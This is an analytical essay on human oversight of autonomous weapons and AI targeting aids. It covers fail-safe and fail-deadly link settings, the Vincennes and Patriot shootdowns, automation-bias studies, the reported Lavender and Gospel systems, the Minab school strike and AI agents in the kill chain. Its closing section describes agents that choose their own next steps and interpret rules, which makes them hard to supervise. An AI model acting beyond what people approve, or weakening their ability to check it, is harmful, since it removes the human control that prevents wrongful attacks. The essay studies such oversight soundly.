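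*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on safety engineering, calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about how well people can deal with complex systems. The US Navy's submarine safety record supports this view. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many different armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

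Whether or not accidents are inevitable, a person who can stop the weapon is useful as long as some faults get past the tests.

### Approval as a circuit breaker

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Trading algorithms reacting to one another at high speed made the fall worse, if they did not cause it. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. On one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. No regulator can halt a war, so Scharre argues that militaries need to build their own circuit breakers.

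Scharre thinks a person who approves each attack can serve as a fail-safe. If a weapon attacks on its own, a single fault can lead straight to a series of wrong attacks. If a person must approve each attack separately, an operator who sees the first go wrong can refuse the second. In Perrow's terms, the person loosens the coupling between one failure and the next. Approval may not prevent the first error, as when Patriot crews fired on allied aircraft in 2003, but Scharre thinks human control kept those errors from leading to many more.

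A human operator is only partly like a market circuit breaker, because the breaker trips automatically at a set price but the operator has to notice that something is wrong. Much of the protection comes instead from the weapon's default of holding fire while a confused operator hesitates.

### How C-RAM divides the work

C-RAM combines an automatic safeguard with a human one. It often protects air bases, where friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as incoming rounds, so the software creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft to keep the system from shooting it down. Before pressing the button, the operator verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

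The software tracks aircraft more precisely and reliably than a person could, but a person can react to events that nobody programmed the software to expect. The person's check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the software's. RTX, which makes the Phalanx gun, says in *Last line of defense* that a newer version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before firing, and an infrared sensor that helps confirm what it is. An operator with an infrared picture might catch a radar error that an operator looking only at the radar track would repeat.

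Sources differ on whether C-RAM has a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), written by an analyst for the US military's Joint Staff, lists it with Phalanx among the autonomous systems that already defend American bases and ships. Scharre relies on a C-RAM operator's account of having to authorise each engagement. He thinks the system could in theory operate safely and lawfully by itself, and that the operator is there in case something unexpected happens. He doesn't say how many shots operators have refused, so his case for having an operator rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

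In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Automatic aiming leaves the human fail-safe in place if a person still has to authorise each shot, but not if the gun fires as soon as it has aimed.

### What a reviewer is worth

A weapon that rarely makes mistakes can still make many if it has enough opportunities. Scharre observes that officials might reasonably consider a weapon fairly safe if it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. But a Pentagon advisory board found that air-defence units may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

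Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon wrongly selects a friendly target in 1 of every 10,000 encounters and has a million encounters during a campaign. The number of wrongful attacks depends heavily on how the reviewer behaves:

| Review before each attack | Calculation | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 | 100 |
| A person judges every case independently and catches 90% of errors | 100 × 0.1 | 10 |
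| A person defers to the machine in 80% of cases and catches 90% of errors in the rest | 80 + (20 × 0.1) | 82 |

Both reviewers are equally good at spotting errors when they look for them, but the first prevents 90 wrongful attacks and the second only 18, because the second usually accepts the machine's answer. Experiments on automation bias suggest how often people do this.

The machine's error rate is hard to establish. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000, and the trials would have to resemble the war in which the weapon was used. Expert judgement is not an easy substitute for testing. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000,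 among managers. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests to Scharre that the engineers were closer. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten offers some protection against a wrong estimate, because they prevent more wrongful attacks when the machine makes more errors than its designers expected.

### The cost of refusing a real threat

A reviewer will also stop some attacks that should go ahead. Suppose the weapon in the same illustration correctly identifies 2,000 real threats and the independent reviewer mistakenly blocks attacks on 5 per cent of them. The reviewer then lets 100 real threats through while preventing 90 wrongful attacks.

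Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the threats are supply trucks, most of those that escape do little immediate damage, and the army may find them again. If they are missiles flying at a crowded ship, letting 100 through could kill far more people than the 90 wrongful attacks would have. The balance also shifts with the number of threats, because the same reviewer would wrongly refuse 1,000 attacks if there were 20,000 threats.

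Delay can do as much harm as refusal. Scharre gives the example of chess. When he wrote, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone if they had long enough to think. With 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. Scharre expected people to need more time to be useful as computers improved, until they could no longer help however long they had. War is less predictable than chess, so human judgement may remain useful for longer, but someone who has two seconds to assess a missile can add little.

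### When the link fails

A distant operator can act as a fail-safe only while the communication link works. Scharre distinguishes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link:

| Setting | Targets a person has already approved | New targets | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | May attack | May not attack | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | May attack | May not attack | Limited, proportional lethal force |
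| Fail-deadly | May attack | May attack | Lethal force |

Even the fail-safe setting can lead to a wrong attack, because nobody can call off a strike that someone approved before the link failed. But the vehicle can't add targets of its own, so the approved list limits the damage.

The fail-dangerous setting makes a drone harder for the enemy to destroy. Scharre thinks the setting might be justified, although the drone could mistake an approaching friendly aircraft for an attacker and shoot it down. A fail-deadly vehicle becomes a fully autonomous weapon as soon as it loses contact. Scharre allows that this could sometimes be less risky for friendly forces, but he is not convinced that effective operations require it. Jam-resistant radios still work over short distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft could approve targets for drones flying ahead.

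An enemy can cut the operator's link to a weapon by jamming, as both sides do in Ukraine. A commander can also cut it deliberately. UNIDIR gives the example of an officer who keeps radio silence to preserve surprise and therefore cannot monitor the weapon or shut it down.

The fail-deadly setting would be especially dangerous in a crisis. If a drone on patrol lost contact and attacked an enemy radar, it might have correctly identified a military target, but the attack could start a war that neither government had chosen.

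### Petrov's doubt

The best-known case of a person doubting a military machine is that of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko signalled that the United States had launched five missiles, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Korducki (2025) recounts that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. But Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launches. He was not certain, but he told his commanders that it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was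 programmed to do.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, doubts accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the alert went up the chain of command automatically. False alarms were fairly common, and Soviet procedure required several confirmations. By Podvig's account, the final decision to fire would have come only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He still thinks it took courage to contradict a system the Soviet military was so proud of.

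Petrov's case shows that a person can be right to doubt a machine's high-confidence warning, but it can't show how often such doubts are right. Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer with the same doubts about a real attack would have delayed a correct warning. Software might also have caught the error. A programmer could have written a rule to treat any attack with so few missiles and no radar confirmation as suspect, although someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

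Petrov's case and two American false alarms support having several independent checks, and enough time to use them, more than they support relying on one person's intuition. In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers initially believed a Soviet attack was under way, but early-warning radars showed that it was not. The next year a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. Commanders told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform President Carter when NORAD realised the mistake.

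### When the human adds errors

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger. Real soldiers have biases, strong emotions and physical limits, especially in combat. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do.

This is a serious objection to letting people select and aim at targets, but a weaker one to giving them a veto. A frightened C-RAM operator may approve a bad shot or refuse a good one, but can't fire at something the system has not proposed. Adding a veto to the same machine cannot increase the number of wrongful attacks, though it may let more real threats through. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 could do more harm because they had to fly the aircraft themselves.

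Heller's prediction also concerns how well machines will comply overall. A type of weapon could make fewer mistakes on average than soldiers do and still repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet.

However, UNIDIR warns that a backup can itself cause accidents by making a system more complicated and encouraging people to take more risks. A military that counts on a reviewer might accept a less accurate weapon or use it in more crowded places. In the illustration above, the deferring reviewer let through 82 of every 100 errors, so the benefit would disappear if the weapon made about 22 per cent more errors. UNIDIR concludes that having humans in the loop is "not a solution in itself". Scharre agrees that the human is in the loop in name only without proper training and a culture of active involvement.

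### A link that an enemy can use

The link that lets an operator stop a weapon may also let an enemy take control of it. Hall describes the worst case as a weapon that acts against its own side. Defense One explains that autonomy could make a takeover easier. An intruder who hijacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to replicate its controls to fly it, but an autonomous weapon would carry out the attack by itself once the intruder had changed its orders.

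One response to the risk of hacking is to cut the weapon's link to its human operators and let it operate alone. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Cutting the link closes one route for hackers, but malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and then nobody can recall the weapon. He expects the benefit of being able to intervene will usually outweigh the added risk of a break-in.

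People can also resist some kinds of deception. A soldier who hears an order over the radio to attack friendly forces may recognise it as a trick, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base will probably suspect a mistake. But a remote operator who recognises the deception still has to stop the weapon, and a software "kill switch" works only if the link is intact and the weapon still obeys commands. The crews of today's automatic ship and base defences are close enough to disable the weapon by hand if the switch fails, which an operator hundreds of miles from a drone can't do.

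## Do people catch the machine's errors in practice?

A person who can stop a weapon must also notice when it needs to be stopped. Singer argues that crews often fail to notice, and his main evidence is two accidents with American air-defence systems, one at sea in 1988 and one in Iraq in 2003. The official investigations support his argument better for the 2003 accident than for the 1988 one.

### Flight 655

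On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, was in semi-automatic mode, the least automated of its four, so people had to decide whether to fire.

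In Singer's account, the crew deferred to the computer. Aegis gave the airliner a symbol that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter, the crew believed the symbol over the hard data, and not one of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged it. The US Navy's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), came close to the opposite conclusion. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported at the time or remembered afterwards:

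| | Aegis data | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Climbing, nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |

Only military aircraft use Mode II, but any aircraft can use Mode III, so the real Mode III signal did not prove that this aircraft was civilian. Still, nothing in the Aegis data indicated that it was an F-14.

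The false reading probably came from awkward equipment. The sailor in charge of identification had to place an electronic gate over an aircraft to query its transponder, and the gate did not follow the aircraft when it moved. He left the gate near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so he may well have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

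When the airliner was about 15 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. Medical officers who studied the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have confused range with altitude.

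If the Department of Defense report is right, Singer is wrong on two points. First, a person, not the computer, identified the plane as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft. Second, an officer did object, jumping up to tell the captain that the plane was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard.

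The Navy's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" deserves some suspicion, because the Navy was judging its own crew and its own expensive new system. But the data behind the finding are strong, because the crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, also saw the aircraft climbing and sending the Mode III code. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. Singer's point still holds in a weaker form, because once someone had entered the F-14 label, the rest of the crew saw it on the same screen as tracks that Aegis had measured correctly.

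Senior officers disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards him and not answering warnings. The captain had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark at which he had planned to fire, and he made the final decision in less than a minute.

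Some of the crew of the *Sides*, 18 miles away, recognised the aircraft as a civilian flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. Their task was easier because the airliner was not heading for their ship and they were not in a gunfight. But their judgement did not stop the *Vincennes* from firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system, which can shoot down both aircraft and missiles, destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The machine made the first mistake in both cases.

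On 24 March Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. A transponder system called Mode IV should have identified the aircraft as friendly, but it failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Mode IV "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery could not fire without human approval, which the operator gave. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led a study of the shootdowns, wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

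Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Finding no ballistic missile, the interceptor probably locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot.

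The operator in the Tornado case approved a wrong classification, while the officer in the F/A-18 case did not realise he was approving anything. More scepticism about the target might have saved the Tornado, but saving the F/A-18's pilot required an officer who understood what the "ready" order would do.

The Patriot crews' training did not suit the war in Iraq. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The Defense Science Board thought this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government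 Executive, 2003).

Hawley criticises the Army more than its operators. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified some targets, but operator training did not cover this. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". He calculates that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate was about one in 20,000, which is reassuring to a pilot. But an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the 18 per cent figure.

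Events in Iraq give some support to Scharre's argument that people who fail to prevent the first mistaken shot can still stop a series of them. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, and they fired no more missiles during the invasion.

Senior commanders, though, stopped the shooting on their second attempt. Their first safeguard, the standby order, failed within nine days. Their second worked partly because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley points out that getting the Air Force's permission to fire would often have taken too long for Patriot to intercept one. The commanders protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up the missile defence Patriot was there to provide.

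### What experiments have found

Accidents show how oversight can fail, but not how often. Psychologists have tried to measure the failure rate since the 1990s, mostly with students and flight simulators.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it kept switching between high and low. When people had nothing to do except monitor the engines, they caught nearly all the missed faults.

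*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65 per cent of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right. A weapons operator who behaved like these students would let through about 65 of every 100 wrongful attacks that the machine recommended. Students in a laboratory have much less at stake than soldiers, but they also have fewer distractions and are in no physical danger.

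Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a military task on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. So a short introduction to AI might make an operator's judgement worse. But the participants were members of the public, so the study does not show how trained air-defence crews would behave.

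Experienced professionals catch more of the machine's errors than beginners do, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

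Human oversight can also help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. If this carries over to weapons, a human check is most valuable where people still judge better than the machine, and it may make decisions worse as the machine improves. But a reviewer who makes the system slightly worse on ordinary days could still be worth having as a fail-safe for the rare day it fails badly.

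### Why people miss errors

Patriot operators may watch for days before they have to make a decision. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant while monitoring a system that nearly always works. A long run of correct results also gives operators good reason to stop checking.

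People who let a machine do a job get less practice at doing it themselves. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of this among Polish doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After they had become used to AI, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The problem is worse in one respect for weapons operators, because the rare emergency in which they must take over is also the hardest thing to practise.

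The *Vincennes* shows how overload can interfere with people's judgement. While the airliner approached, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and his air-defence adviser was also relaying reports by radio to the regional headquarters. The Department of Defense report concluded that this extra task made it harder for the adviser to assess the aircraft independently.

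Checking also does little good when a person can see only the machine's answer. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, in the words of the Defense Science Board, with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters. Consoles on the *Vincennes* showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but the large displays the captain used could not show altitude in real time. Before firing, he asked the regional commander for approval. The commander agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data to check whether it was an F-14, so his approval relied on the crew's mistake and added little protection.

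Finally, operators have reason to fear overruling a machine that turns out to be right. A Patriot operator who refused all 11 engagements in Iraq would have saved two aircraft and let nine missiles through. The crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile was coming for their own radar. The captain of the *Vincennes* knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS *Stark*, the year before. After that attack, commanders had told captains that they could defend their ships without waiting to be fired on. Firing by mistake can be punished too, but the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the officer who gave the "ready" order is a weaker deterrent than the threat of a missile.

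### What helps

Some of the most obvious-sounding ways to help people catch a machine's errors do little. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice. Teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice but did not help them notice what the automation had missed. An operator with this training might question Patriot's classification of a Tornado jet as a missile but still overlook a missile that Patriot had not detected.

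Explanations of the machine's reasoning don't reliably solve the problem either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, defence and other fields, and reports that detailed explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept the machine's answer. Too many warnings can have a similar effect, because people start to ignore them. The paper includes no new experiment, but it gives designers a reason to test an explanation on real operators before they count it as a safeguard.

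The 1993 study points to two measures that help much more. The first is to give operators fewer other tasks, from which an army can gain a lot. Volunteers who only watched the engines missed almost nothing, while those who also flew the aircraft caught about a third of the failures. The second is to vary the system's reliability, which raised detection to about 82 per cent even among people busy with other tasks. An army can do this by including failures in training, since it would not make a weapon less reliable to keep its crew alert.

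After the *Vincennes* disaster, Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large displays and a way for the transponder gate to follow the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The two technical changes address known causes of the accident, so they are sensible even if they don't make crews better at catching other errors.

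After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army also added similar incidents to training, taught operators how to question the system's classifications, and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It tested a new coordination centre that would give battalion commanders a fuller picture of the airspace. Early results were disappointing. Hawley watched a test unit prepare for upgraded software in 2005 and 2006, and reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the simulated battles. He blames the unit's poor preparation, which makes it hard to tell how much the new software and the centre could have helped.

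A decade later, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. He still saw similar errors in tests, particularly when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for. He recommends giving crews long practice on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system. The Army had not substantially lengthened its courses, and it was still moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

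## Is a person who approves AI-recommended targets still deciding?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to accept or reject the machine's classification. Officers who plan air strikes in advance often have hours or days and face no apparent missile attack. But before they see a target, software called a decision-support system may have searched the intelligence, picked out the target and placed it near the top of a list. The officers formally make the decision, but how much they actually decide depends on what the software has already determined.

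### Before the approval

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. Someone first decides which data to gather, such as phone records, drone video and social media contacts. The system then scores each person by how closely they resemble known members, and someone sets the score above which a person counts as a suspect.

That threshold greatly affects who is on the list. If the city has a million adults, of whom 20,000 belong to the group, a low threshold might flag 90 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else. The list would contain 18,000 members and 9,800 other people, so about 35 per cent of the names would be wrong. A higher threshold might flag 70 per cent of the members and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which gives 14,000 members and 980 others, or about 7 per cent wrong. A commander who wants more targets can lower the threshold, and a reviewer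 who sees one name at a time may not notice.

The system may also rank the targets and suggest a weapon and a time for each strike. An officer who has time to review only 50 targets won't see those ranked lower. If the screen offers only ways to strike, the officer has to think of alternatives, such as watching the building for another day, without being prompted. A commander's deadline also limits how long the officer can spend on each target.

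Using AI to recommend targets does not make a weapon autonomous, because a person still formally selects the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer approved is not an autonomous weapon, even if software proposed the coordinates and the officer barely glanced at them. A military can therefore truthfully say that a human is in the loop for every strike, even if software does most of the choosing.

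### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known examples come from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and, according to press reports, one called Lavender to identify people.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

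One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This check could have removed only the women among them.

The Israeli military denies this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the strike records, so the figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent remain the claims of anonymous insiders, though several of them described the same practice.

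The military has been more open about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day. An anonymous source told +972 that a person looks over such targets before each attack but need not spend long on them. The magazine gave no error rate for Gospel. In November 2023, the military said it was aiming for a complete match between Gospel's recommendations and its analysts' identifications.

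If the analysts' decisions always match the system's recommendations, the system may have become excellent, or the analysts may have stopped questioning it. To find out which, the military would have to ask analysts to assess some of the same targets without showing them the recommendations.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

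The United States has not accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN investigators concluded the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. If they are right, the missile worked but was aimed at the wrong target, as with the church in Serbia in 1999.

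The mistake began long before anyone used AI. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input.

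The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, drawing on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Planners fed the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. The school emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

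The officials also said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

Human checks were also limited. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, though the officials do not know whether a review would have caught the error. US doctrine also makes a separate process, target vetting, optional. In vetting, officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but any vetting this site received did not correct its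 label.

Unnamed investigators say they found that staff relied too much on AI, but outsiders cannot yet check this because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to keep the nearly complete investigation private until after the elections at the earliest.

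There is less evidence for the more dramatic allegation that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish this, and Cooper says that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. He is probably right, but we can't judge how meaningful that decision was until the Pentagon discloses what the person could see and how long they had.

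Militaries have made the same kind of error without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such a mistake did not have the embassy's correct location. If the officials' account of Minab is accurate, Maven helped the military act faster on an old error, while some of the staff wrongly assumed that the software was checking for errors.

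### How fast is too fast?

On 16 September, the day before the UN investigators published their findings, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on decision-support systems, autonomous targeting tools and the erosion of human control. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None of them represented the Pentagon or a company that sells it software, so the hearing was better suited to presenting the concern than to testing it.

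The pace of the war shows why they were worried. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare targets in advance and many people can review them at once, so this figure doesn't measure how long people spent considering each target.

Staffing may matter as much as the speed of the software. Suppose one person needed an hour to check each of 1,000 targets for civilians. Ten people working 40 hours a week would finish in two and a half weeks, while one person would need about six months. The Pentagon could have made time for these checks by using a larger team, shortening the list or starting later.

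### When an agent chooses the questions

The systems described so far mostly sort and score information by criteria that people set in advance. Militaries now want AI agents, programs built around a large language model that can take a goal in plain language, plan the steps, use other software and judge whether they have finished. In 2025 Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* described Thunderforge, an early American effort to give military planners AI-assisted planning and automated workflows. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon goes further and promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

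In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) gives an example of what AI agents would change. A commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks an agent to work out which. With older software, someone would have had to program in advance what to look for. The agent can search all the available sensor data by itself, find that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and identify the most likely truck. If the match is uncertain, it can send a drone for another look. It can also decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to consult a person.

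Davidovic argues that people lose initiative and interpretation when they rely on an AI agent. Initiative includes deciding what to find out next and when to stop looking. Interpretation includes deciding what ambiguous evidence and the commander's order mean. Even if programmers write a rule about when the agent must ask a human, the agent's language model has to interpret it.

The agent's memory makes supervision even harder. If shade from trees once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent might accept a less certain match the next time. A supervisor who saw it treat two similar vehicles differently could not easily tell whether it was using information they lacked or had made a mistake.

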